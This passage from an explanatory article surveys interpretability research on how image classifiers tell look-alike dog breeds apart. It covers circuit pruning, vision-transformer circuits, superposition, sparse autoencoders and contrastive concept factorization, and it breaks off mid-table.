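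After layer 4c, InceptionV1 has four more layers before the 1,024 entries of h. Olah and colleagues mention detectors of floppy ears in its later layers. These detectors would be well suited to recognising a Norfolk terrier. To explain the breed decision, someone would have to follow the weights from such a neuron through the remaining layers to h, then multiply by the difference between the two breeds' final weights. *Zoom In* doesn't do this for any pair of breeds.

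Continuing by hand would be laborious, since the researchers describe their approach as spending thousands of hours on neurons and connections. It would also be hard because many later neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, InceptionV1 stores part of its evidence for cars in neurons that mainly detect dogs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them matter.

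### Pruning AlexNet

Automated methods reduce the manual labour. Most start from a chosen neuron or class, score every connection by how much it contributes, and discard those with low scores. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) does this by tracing attributions from layer to layer. It recovered a circuit for cars in InceptionV1. It also recovered known part-whole relationships in a version of the network fine-tuned on a dataset containing them.

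Each method may discard connections that matter, so it needs a measure of faithfulness, meaning how closely the remaining circuit reproduces the whole network's behavior. Studies use different measures, so their scores can't be compared.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, pruned kernels, the grids of weights that link one neuron to another. Their preferred method scores a kernel by multiplying each activation it produces by the target neuron's gradient with respect to that activation, taking the absolute value, and averaging over positions. They removed the lowest-scoring kernels without retraining the rest, ran 2,000 ImageNet photographs through the pruned network, and correlated the target neuron's activations with its original activations.

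In a version of AlexNet trained to have many weights near zero, every neuron tested could lose half of the kernels leading to it and still produce activations that correlated above 0.99 with the originals. Some neurons' activations stayed close to the originals with only one kernel in a thousand. One neuron in AlexNet's third convolutional layer had 12,864 kernels leading to it, and a circuit of 13 reproduced its activations closely. The diagram of those 13 suggests that the neuron mainly responds to a magenta dot to the right of centre, although its synthesized image looks much more complicated.

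The method also separated two responses of a single neuron. This neuron, in the fifth convolutional layer of the same sparse AlexNet, responded both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned once to preserve its response to the terriers and once to preserve its response to the metal. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged after that, and each could keep its response to its own category while losing its response to the other. When the researchers instead split the same pictures at random, the two circuits were nearly the same, so pruning twice did not by itself cause the separation.

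Pruning for Norfolk terriers and then for Norwich terriers in the same way could show whether a terrier neuron responds to both through one computation or two, but the correlation measure would be too coarse for this. The 2,000 photographs included two from each class, so only about 236 showed dogs. A pruned circuit could correlate very well with the original by being active for dogs and inactive for everything else, even if it no longer distinguished any breed from another.

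*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extended the approach from single neurons to AlexNet's 1,000 class scores, including those for every breed. Its measure, circuit substitution accuracy, is how well a pruned circuit replaces the original output neuron. The median circuit needed 5.0 per cent of the connections to reach 85 per cent of the unpruned score.

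Pruning often improved the score. At its peak, the circuit scored 188 per cent of the unpruned baseline, with a median of 13.3 per cent of connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes this inhibition. If so, the pruned circuits may be least faithful to the full network when telling similar breeds apart. For example, if a Norwich terrier's pointed ears lower the score for "Norfolk terrier", a circuit without that negative connection would recognise Norfolks just as readily but could more easily mistake a Norwich for one.

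Depending on the pair, two categories shared from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent of their circuitry. The published abstract doesn't name the pairs, though look-alike breeds would plausibly be near the top of that range.

### A schipperke and a soccer ball

Pruning for a class gives one circuit for everything the class score depends on. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, instead look for many small circuits that the network uses on a single photograph, each for one visual concept. They start from neurons whose activation for this photograph ranks in the top 1 per cent across all photographs, and work forward through the network.

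To decide whether a neuron connects to one in the next layer, they use two scores. The first is sensitivity. They set the earlier neuron to zero, record how far each neuron in the next layer falls, and divide by the total fall. The second compares the photographs that activate the two neurons most strongly:

S = |top photographs of both| / |top photographs of the earlier neuron|

If 4 of the earlier neuron's top 10 are also in the later neuron's top 10, S is 0.4. A connection has to score well on both. The second score keeps the circuits readable, but it also discards any connection that turns features into something different, such as ears and a snout into a head.

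Their faithfulness test is ablation. They switched off every neuron in a photograph's circuits and compared the loss with switching off the same number of neurons elsewhere. The table gives the average logit over 100 ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Intact | Circuits off | Neurons outside the circuits off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
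| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

The circuits evidently contain neurons that affect the model's output, especially in the two ResNets. But Kwon and colleagues don't report margins between classes, so the logits of similar breeds may have fallen just as far.

Kwon and colleagues analysed one error about a dog, in which a ResNet-50 labelled a schipperke, a small black breed, as a soccer ball. They extracted the circuits from the network's last block, then switched each one off or doubled its activations and measured the change in the schipperke logit. Switching off raised the logit most for a circuit whose typical photographs resembled soccer-ball pictures, and doubling raised it most for one whose typical photographs resembled schipperkes.

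This explains a mistake between a dog and a ball well because anyone can tell the two circuits' typical photographs apart. But if a ResNet-50 called a Norfolk terrier a Norwich, the typical photographs for both circuits might well show small brown terriers. In a study with 33 participants, more than 90 per cent found the connections in these circuits appropriate, but the study measured how sensible the circuits look. Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that some strong connections are hard to interpret and that one concept may be spread over several circuits.

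### Two corgis in a vision transformer

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision transformers, is the closest that circuit research has come to examining a pair of look-alike breeds. Each component in these networks adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. The components are attention heads, which move information between patches of the image, and small blocks of ordinary neurons. An edge is one component's contribution to the input of a later one, and a circuit is a set of edges.

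To find the circuit for Pembroke corgis, Żukowska and colleagues paired ordinary photographs of Pembrokes with copies in which a program had cut out the dog and filled the hole with plausible background. They then went through the edges one at a time, replacing what each carries for the real photograph with what it carries for the dogless copy. If the Pembroke logit hardly changed, they left the edge replaced. The remaining edges form the circuit. Edges that carry only background drop out because both pictures have the same background.

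The faithfulness measure is accuracy. A circuit E_C is faithful if

M(all edges) − M(E_C) ≤ ε

where M is the share of photographs of the class that the network gets right and ε is a small tolerance. In ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges had nearly perfect accuracy. The best competing method needed about ten times as many edges to do as well.

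The corgi comparison used a different network, OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP that classifies a photograph by matching it to the names of the classes. Żukowska and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits A and B by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The circuits for the Pembroke and the Cardigan, the two corgi breeds, overlapped much more with each other than with the circuits for a revolver or a tench. Circuits for dog breeds in general shared more of their most stable edges with one another than with circuits for unrelated classes.

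Repeating the circuit search for a single class gives different circuits, so the edges left after subtracting one corgi breed's circuit from the other's may not all reflect a difference between the breeds. Żukowska and colleagues ran the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs, and the overlap between runs was 0.6 to 0.8. At an overlap of 0.7, two 1,000-edge circuits for the same class share about 820 edges, and each has about 180 that the other lacks. Across ten test classes, 34.5 per cent of edges appeared in at least 90 per cent of the runs. Larger samples gave more consistent circuits, and edges from attention heads were the least stable.

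Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as real redundancy, with several overlapping sets of edges that can do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found the same thing in language models. It extracted 75 circuits from five models for a sequence-copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges, but those found for one frequency band mostly worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the performance. Different edges alone therefore don't show that a network treats two breeds differently. To show that, one would have to compare the edges that recur in nearly every Pembroke run with those that recur in nearly every Cardigan run.

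### An edge is only an address

Suppose someone did this and found one edge that was always in the Pembroke circuit and never in the Cardigan circuit. They would know that a certain attention head sends information to a certain block in another layer and that this matters for Pembrokes, but not whether the information concerns, for example, the ears, tail or coat colour. In OpenCLIP, an edge carries 768 numbers for each of 50 positions, or 38,400 numbers per photograph, and the list of edges includes none of them. Żukowska and colleagues suggest looking next at which neurons within an edge carry interpretable information.

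The breeds might also differ only in the values their shared edges carry. An edge in both circuits could convey ear size, with large values for a Cardigan and small ones for a Pembroke. All the class scores belong to one node of the graph, so the separate weights that each class applies in the last step don't appear as separate edges. The two circuits could therefore be identical, with an overlap of 1, even in a network that never confused the two breeds.

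The choice of comparison picture makes this worse. With the dog removed, nearly everything that distinguishes a corgi from an empty lawn counts as part of the circuit, including all that the two breeds share. M also measures accuracy only on Pembroke photographs, so a circuit that classified every corgi as a Pembroke would get a perfect score. Żukowska and colleagues did search for circuits that separate two classes, and found that they mostly reused edges that were in both classes' own circuits. But the ten classes in that experiment included only one dog, the English springer, so no two breeds were compared.

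Both problems have a fairly simple remedy. The second picture could show a Cardigan in the same pose and place as the Pembroke instead of an empty lawn, and the method could keep the edges that change the margin between the two breeds' logits. Edges that carry "corgi" equally for both breeds would then drop out. Running the resulting circuit on new photographs of both breeds would test whether it could still tell them apart. A circuit that passed would leave far fewer edges to examine, but someone would still have to find out what each one carries.

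## Can mixed neurons be separated into breed features?

A connection is hardest to interpret when the neurons it links are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. If InceptionV1 does this, its activations could contain a feature for folded ears even though no single neuron represents them, and a method that undoes the mixing might recover that feature.

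### Cars among the dog neurons

Layer 4c of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars and apparently nothing else. It combines detectors of windows, car bodies and wheels, and responds most when the windows are above the wheels. The next layer has no equally clean car detector. Olah and colleagues found that it spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggest that sharing neurons between features lets the network use fewer of them, and that later layers can still recover each feature as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

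A made-up layer with two neurons and three features shows how this could work. Floppy ears activate neuron 1, pricked ears activate neuron 2, and a car activates both. With n₁ and n₂ as the two activations, three neurons in the next layer can recover the features using only weights, a bias and a ReLU:

floppy = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

pricked = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

car = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

| In the picture | n₁ | n₂ | Floppy | Pricked | Car |
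|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ears | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pricked ears | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Floppy ears and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Floppy and pricked ears | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The recovery is exact when only one feature is present. When a floppy-eared dog stands in front of a car, the ear value is correct but the car value is too high. Two dogs with different ears at the same position produce the same activations as a car. If such pictures are rare, the network loses less from these errors than it gains from having a third feature. Larger layers have much more room for extra features. A layer with 500 neurons has only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but far more at nearly right angles, and features stored along these interfere only slightly.

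Now suppose the network uses ears to choose between the floppy-eared Norfolk terrier and the prick-eared Norwich by adding n₁ − n₂ to the Norfolk's margin. Cars have no effect on this choice, because neuron 2 cancels neuron 1's response to them, but someone who looks at neuron 1 alone will conclude that both floppy ears and cars count towards "Norfolk". Ablation is misleading too, because switching off neuron 1 in a photograph of a car leaves activations of 0 and 1, which have the same effect on the next layer as pricked ears. A neuron-by-neuron account of the breeds could therefore give the wrong idea of what the network uses even if every number in it were correct.

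Researchers disagree about how common mixed neurons are. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* claims that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found polysemantic ones. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that individual neurons are mostly understandable. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. That estimate may not apply to InceptionV1, which is an image classifier and whose ReLUs remove negative activations. Olah's group could not explain most of the neurons in InceptionV1's later layers, though some of those may have a single function that is hard to name.

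### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Let x be the activations of a layer at one position in the image. In the simplest version, which Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds x from the result:

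z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is usually several times as long as x. Each feature j has its own column of W_dec, a direction d_j in the layer's activation space, so x̂ is a constant plus the sum of all the z_j d_j. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that discourages using many features at once. Neither term uses breed labels.

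In the two-neuron example, the penalty separates cars from ears. Suppose every direction d_j has length 1, a common restriction. The autoencoder can rebuild a car's activations (1, 1) by using floppy ears and pricked ears at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also use a third feature that points diagonally, at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the third feature because its penalty is lower. However, the autoencoder will also use this car feature for the two dogs with different ears, because they produce the same activations.

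Many recent autoencoders replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. This fixes how many features can be active. Combined with other changes to training, it also reduces the number of dead features, which never activate.

To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually collect the image patches that activate it most, as they do for neurons. To switch it off, they set z_j to zero and pass the rebuilt activations to the rest of the network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretations need controlled experiments of this kind as well as pictures.

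For breeds, the most convenient place for an autoencoder is the last set of activations, h. Removing feature j from h lowers the margin between breeds a and b by exactly

z_j (w_a − w_b)·d_j

In AlexNet, separating the neurons into features could replace the contributions of 4,096 unnamed neurons with those of perhaps a few dozen features, plus a remainder for the reconstruction error. That would be progress if the features had clear meanings.

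### Dog features found so far

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers. The autoencoders recovered curve detectors for orientations that individual neurons did not cover, and split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. Curves are a good test because researchers already knew what the missing detectors should look like, but nobody has a comparable list of expected features for dogs.

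Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, moved on to layers 4a to 4e, where the dog detectors are. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer had neurons, allowed 32 of them to be active at once, and was trained on about a billion sets of activations. Bozoukov used only the ten positions with the largest activations in each photograph, so that the autoencoders would not learn mostly about backgrounds.

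Layers in InceptionV1 have parallel branches with kernels of different sizes, and from 4b onwards the features concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch were mostly about animals. In 4b they responded to animals in particular poses or positions, and by 4d and 4e some seemed specific to kinds of dog. Bozoukov also traced one path from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b, through an animal feature in 4c, to a feature for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs in 4d. The path starts like the dog-head circuit, but the feature for fluffy white fur comes closer to a breed than anything in that circuit.

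However, these names are imprecise. Bozoukov describes the animal feature in 4c as detecting faces in one part of the paper and as detecting animals near the bottom of the picture in another. Several breeds, including the Samoyed and the Great Pyrenees, have fluffy white fur. The study didn't test whether any feature affects a choice between breeds.

Olson and colleagues looked for features that match whole branches of ImageNet's class hierarchy. They trained one autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of a large version of DINOv2, which had learned from images without labels. For each feature they took the set C of classes that activate it, found the smallest WordNet category H containing them all, and computed

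coverage = (classes in C) / (ImageNet classes in H)

A feature active only for the Pembroke and the Cardigan would have a coverage of 1, because "corgi" contains just those two classes. A feature active only for the Pembroke and the malamute would have a coverage of about 0.02, because the smallest category containing both is "dog", which has 118 classes.

At layer 36, 90 features covered more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. Olson and colleagues' examples include whales, woodwind instruments and warships. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. The autoencoders can evidently find groups that nobody labelled. But a perfect corgi feature would not distinguish the two corgi breeds unless it responded more strongly to one than to the other.

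Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, tested autoencoders on ten randomly chosen ImageNet dog breeds. The autoencoders extracted features from either DINOv2's ordinary activations or its "centroids", which summarise how a part of the network would respond to small changes in its input. The researchers then trained linear classifiers to name the breed from the active features. The classifiers were more accurate on new photographs when the features came from centroids.

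Walker and colleagues also picked a photograph and found the six others whose active features overlapped with it most. With both kinds of input, all six showed the same breed, so the features keep information about breed. With centroids, the dogs also held their heads in the same position, which they take as a sign of more coherent features. They may be right, but head position doesn't help tell breeds apart. The test also used ten random breeds, which are easier to tell apart than ten terrier breeds.

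The most breed-specific feature comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes both images and text. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained autoencoders on it in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. Feature 47247 responded to pugs in images, and other features responded to dogs in general and to dogs with their tongues out. But the text that activated the pug feature centred on the word "umpire". Another feature responded to descriptions of Pomeranians in text and to city skylines in images. Both features therefore seem breed-specific only when images or text are considered alone. Since the model isn't an ImageNet classifier, an ImageNet network may have no equivalent features.

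### Does switching off a feature move the margin?

None of these studies reports how much a dog feature contributes to the margin between two breeds. The closest measurement is for aircraft, which also come in many look-alike types, and appears in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Sharma (2026) fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, to recognise 70 aircraft families with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Sharma then trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features to reconstruct the activations of the network's last stage, a 7 by 7 grid with 768 numbers at each position.

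Sharma picked eight features that looked meaningful, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most and compared switching the feature off to blurring that part of the photograph. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class.

| Change | Average fall in margin | Answers changed, % |
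|---|---|---|
| Feature off at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0 |
| Feature off at all 49 positions | 0.113 | 0 |
| Strongest patch blurred | 0.623 | 1.5 |
| 3 by 3 block around that patch blurred | 4.909 | 22.0 |
| Random 3 by 3 block blurred | 1.106 | 4.5 |

A fall of 0.113 changes the answer only if the correct class was ahead by less than that, at odds below about 1.12 to 1. Blurring around the features did over four times as much damage as blurring at random, so the features do mark important places. But they account for very little of what the network uses there. The most extreme case was a feature for the fairings that cover the flap mechanism under a wing. Blurring the area around the feature cut the margin by 6.294 and changed 54 per cent of answers, while switching the feature off everywhere left the average margin unchanged to three decimal places.

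Sharma concludes that the evidence is distributed over many features and positions. This is the most natural reading, because blurring a 3 by 3 block disturbs everything in an area covering up to 18 per cent of the picture. Another possibility is that the autoencoder learned several near-copies of each feature, so that removing one has little effect while the others remain. Switching off groups of related features, which Sharma proposes as future work, would help distinguish the two explanations. If breed decisions work the same way, identifying one feature for husky eyes would explain only a small part of the margin.

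### Are these the network's own features?

Sharma's autoencoder explained 99.78 per cent of the variance in the activations, but it could still have lost the differences between similar breeds. Most of the variance comes from large differences, such as whether the picture shows a dog or a bus. If the difference between malamutes and huskies made up 0.1 per cent of the variance, an autoencoder could lose it completely and still explain 99.9 per cent. A better check for breeds would be to feed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the network and count how many breed classifications change.

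Reconstruction error also complicates switching features off, because replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction introduces errors as well as removing the chosen feature. Sharma therefore measured each effect against a reconstruction with no feature removed. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) keep the original activations and subtract only the feature's contribution, z_j d_j, so whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays unchanged.

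A deeper problem is that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn different lists of features, because many lists give nearly the same loss. Walker and colleagues report a related mismatch between feature directions in DINOv2 and those in its successor, DINOv3. For many features from ordinary activations, the closest match had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, where 1 means the same direction. Features from centroids matched much better. The two networks differ, so this comparison doesn't measure how much repeated training runs disagree. Still, anyone who claims to have found a malamute feature should show that it reappears in a second run.

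In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested how well autoencoder features match properties that people recognise. They used CUB bird photographs, which are labelled for 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern. They trained autoencoders on image summaries from CLIP and DINOv2, then searched for the feature, or small group of features, whose activity best matched each attribute. All the autoencoders trained on CLIP did much worse than a linear classifier trained on the same summaries, so the summaries contained information about the attributes that the features didn't isolate.

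An autoencoder's features may not match breed attributes one to one. In feature splitting, the autoencoder divides one attribute among several features. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per attribute, their search used five or fewer for half of the attributes and more than five for the rest. In absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a general one in some cases. For example, a "pricked ears" feature might not activate on Siberian huskies because a "husky" feature does instead. Someone reading a list of the active features would then wrongly conclude that pricked ears play no part in recognising huskies.

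Features can also lose information about location. The features that best matched "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange underparts. A dog feature that responded to tan fur anywhere would not capture the pattern of tan marks that identifies a Rottweiler.

Klotz and colleagues then edited photographs to change one attribute at a time, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and kept 2,933 pairs. With top-k autoencoders on CLIP, longer feature lists matched the labels better, up to a point, but responded less reliably to the edits. Features matched to unedited attributes also switched on or off in about 21 per cent of cases. Klotz and colleagues consider that rate low, but it would make it hard to tell which property of a dog had changed. They also found that a common score for whether features have a single meaning, which Liao and colleagues use to support their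 method, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from an untrained one.

The human labels are also imperfect, and a feature might track something real that no label covers. The autoencoders could therefore describe the network well even though their features agree only weakly with the labels, but this doesn't help someone who wants an explanation in words.

### What does a pug feature detect?

Suppose an ImageNet network had a feature that responded only to pugs and added 3 to the margin between "pug" and "French bulldog". Knowing this would be hardly more informative than knowing the prediction, because we still wouldn't know whether the feature responded to the black mask, the wrinkles or the curled tail. Liao and colleagues used one model to describe the image regions that activated each feature and another to summarise what the descriptions had in common. When a feature responds to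 only one breed, a procedure like this will tend to return the breed's name.

Gu and colleagues measured how much such descriptions leave out. They gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, a written description of a feature and had it choose which of two similar images activated the feature more. It was right only 59 to 63 per cent of the time on birds and cars, and 71 to 74 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Replacing the description with the images that most activate the feature helped somewhat, and adding images that barely activate it helped more.

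They also found that two features can respond to the same parts of an image for different reasons, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. To distinguish such features, they strengthened or weakened one and used another network to turn the altered activations back into a picture. One feature seemed to concern pale tail feathers, a tail's pose or birds in flight, and strengthening it turned the tail white. Using these pictures alongside images that activate a feature strongly and weakly raised accuracy to between 69 and 75 per cent on birds and cars.

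The same method could show whether strengthening a pug feature shortens the dog's muzzle or darkens its face. However, the network that generates the image might itself add wrinkles to any shortened face, because the two usually go together. When Gu and colleagues altered one feature at a time, in the parts of the image where it was most active, the feature's measured response moved in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time.

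## What tips the decision between two look-alike breeds?

A sparse autoencoder learns one set of features for all images, and nothing in its training favours features that separate one breed from another. Some researchers instead start with two classes, look inside the network for what distinguishes them, and then try to change the network's answer from one to the other. These studies, one of which is about malamutes and Siberian huskies, are the most direct evidence on how ImageNet networks choose between look-alike breeds.

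### Why malamute, and why not husky?

Someone who asks why a network called a dog a malamute usually has another breed in mind. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) draws on work in philosophy and psychology suggesting that people usually ask "why P rather than Q?", not just "why P?". Q, the foil, is an alternative they expected, and an explanation that answers such a question is called contrastive. For example, mentioning the spout may be enough to explain why a vessel is a teapot rather than a vase, although a teapot has many other properties.

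For look-alike breeds, the questions with and without a foil can have completely different answers. In this invented example, five properties of a photograph contribute to the logits for malamute and husky:

| Property | Malamute logit | Husky logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick grey fur | +6.0 | +5.8 | +0.2 |
| Pricked ears | +3.0 | +3.4 | −0.4 |
| Broad muzzle | +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Pale eyes | −0.2 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
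| Grass | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Total | 10.8 | 10.0 | +0.8 |

The fur is the best short explanation for the malamute logit, since it supplies more than half of it. But the fur doesn't explain why the classifier chose malamute over husky, because malamute would still be ahead by 0.6 without it. Husky would win by 0.4 without the muzzle and by 0.1 without the grass, even though the grass supplies less than a twentieth of the malamute logit. The choice of malamute over husky can therefore be explained equally by the muzzle or the grass.

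*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose change is enough to change the prediction. In the table, the muzzle is one such set and the grass is another, so there are two correct answers to what tips the decision. The definition accepts a change to any other class, so a study of breeds also has to specify which breed the prediction must change to (the foil). Otherwise, hiding the dog might be the easiest way to change a "malamute" prediction.

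Vermeire and Martens also point out that a ranking of the evidence for one class doesn't show how much of the picture would have to change to alter the classifier's answer, or whether one part of the picture matters only because another part is there.

### Splitting activations into a few concepts

To fill in such a table for a real network, researchers can use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to condense a late layer's activations into concept directions, usually between five and a few dozen, and give each direction a row. Individual neurons would make too many rows, since a late layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them.

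Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, apply it to one class at a time. They gather the photographs that the network assigns to the class, including the ones it gets wrong, because they want to explain the network and not the labels. They cut random crops from the photographs, enlarge each crop to the network's input size, and record its activations at a chosen layer. With n crops and p neurons, this gives a table A with n rows and p columns. NMF approximates it by the product of two smaller tables:

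A ≈ U Wᵀ, where no entry of U or W is negative

W contains r concept directions, each a list of p numbers, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. A program adjusts U and W to minimize the squared difference between A and U Wᵀ.

Suppose a layer has three neurons. A crop of an ear gives the activations (2, 0, 1), a crop of plain fur gives (0, 3, 0), and a crop of an ear surrounded by fur gives (2, 3, 1). Two directions, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), are enough to rebuild all three sets of activations. The ear crop contains 1 unit of the first direction, the fur crop contains 3 units of the second, and the mixed crop contains both amounts. NMF finds the directions, but a person has to name them "ear" and "fur" by looking at the crops that contain the most of each.

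Because no entry is negative, concepts can only add up, which makes them easier to interpret than directions that may cancel each other out. But the concepts for a class need not be parts of the object. For "chain saw", Fel and colleagues found concepts in a ResNet-50 that seem to be the engine and the blade, and also human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

The factorization is generally not unique, because different pairs of tables can fit the same activations. The program only finds a solution that small adjustments don't improve. The researcher also chooses how many concepts to extract. When a concept seems to mix several things, Fel and colleagues take the 10 per cent of crops where it is strongest and factorize again at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged its components.

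A concept that makes sense to people may play no part in the decision. To check this, Fel and colleagues multiply the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and run the rest of the network. If Y is the output and M the random multipliers, the importance of concept i is

S_i = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except M_i)] / Var(Y)

This is the average share of the output's variation that remains when only concept i varies. If Y is the malamute logit, a concept that malamutes share with huskies can score very high.

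Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT's explanations help people predict a network's answers, using the procedure of Colin and colleagues. On a scale where 1 means no benefit, CRAFT scored 1.53 on huskies and wolves, where the background revealed the answer, and 1.15 on leaves. It scored only 0.87 on red foxes and kit foxes. By the last session, people who had studied its explanations correctly predicted 49.4 per cent of the network's answers, while people who had studied none predicted 58.8 per cent. One possible reason is that each explanation covered a single class, and the two foxes may share most of their concepts.

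### Malamute against husky

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) encountered the same problem with sled dogs in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*. They studied a layer about 40 layers into a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes.

They first analysed each breed separately. For malamutes, they took up to 60 validation photographs that the network labelled "malamute", whatever the true label. They used an attribution method to score each position in the layer by its contribution to the malamute logit. They then discarded positions with negative scores, multiplied the activations at each remaining position by its score, and used NMF to extract six concepts. To show what each concept meant, they searched all 50,000 validation images for the 32-pixel-wide patches whose activations were closest to it in direction.

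The patches for malamutes and those for huskies both showed mainly noses, eyes and ears. Herdt and Otero Baguer called the two sets virtually indistinguishable and concluded that nobody could learn from them why the network predicts one breed rather than the other.

The malamute concepts also failed a test. If six patches capture the features the network uses to recognise a malamute, a picture made by stacking them should be classified as a malamute. The stacked patches averaged a probability of 0.14 for malamute, 0.16 for Siberian husky and 0.37 for Eskimo dog, so they seem to represent sled dogs in general. At this layer, stacked patches produced the intended class for only 22.0 per cent of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 56.3 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Herdt and Otero Baguer advise against trusting the method for classes that fail the test.

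They then looked for concepts that separate the breeds. From each breed's photographs they collected the activations at positions with at least a quarter of the highest credit in the picture. They trained a linear classifier to tell the malamute activations from the husky activations. For the activations x at one position, it computes

z = w·x + b

where a positive z means "more like malamute". They applied this classifier to every position in the malamute photographs, replaced x by max(0, z)·x, and ran NMF again. This removes everything on the husky side and gives most weight to whatever lies furthest on the malamute side. They did the same for huskies with the sides reversed.

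Now the concepts differed. Most of the husky concepts still showed parts of the head, but one showed larger eyes. Only one malamute concept showed part of a head, while three others showed dogs' feet on grass, grass alone, and what looked like the tops of human heads. When Herdt and Otero Baguer stacked the new malamute patches, the probability of "malamute" rose from 0.14 to 0.50.

The rise suggests that the contrast found something the network uses, but the individual names are less certain. "Larger eyes" could mean that the network's husky photographs were taken from closer up, because a patch of fixed width shows a bigger eye when the dog fills more of the frame. Grass could come out as "malamute" because it is more common in malamute photographs, even if it hardly affects the network's answer. This is possible because Herdt and Otero Baguer used the network's own credit to choose the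 activations for training the linear classifier, but then applied the classifier to every position.

The researchers separately tested whether directions found this way affect the network's answers. They took photographs of one class, shifted the activations towards another class by ten different amounts, and kept the amount that worked best. This changed the answer to the intended class for 79.5 per cent of the pairs of classes in the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but only 34.3 per cent in the ordinary ResNet-50. The target classes were chosen at random, so hardly any pairs would have been two similar breeds. The difference is still a reason not to assume that an ordinary ResNet-50 separates malamutes from huskies in the same way as the adversarially trained one.

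### Pasting in a person

A dog's breed doesn't depend on whether a person is standing next to it, so Herdt and Otero Baguer tested the human heads directly. They pasted a picture of a person into the lower right corner of 60 photographs that the network labelled "Siberian husky". Because the picture also covered part of each photograph, they repeated the test with a black patch. The table gives the average probabilities, with the ratio between them added.

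| Photographs | Husky | Malamute | Husky ÷ malamute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 | 1.86 |
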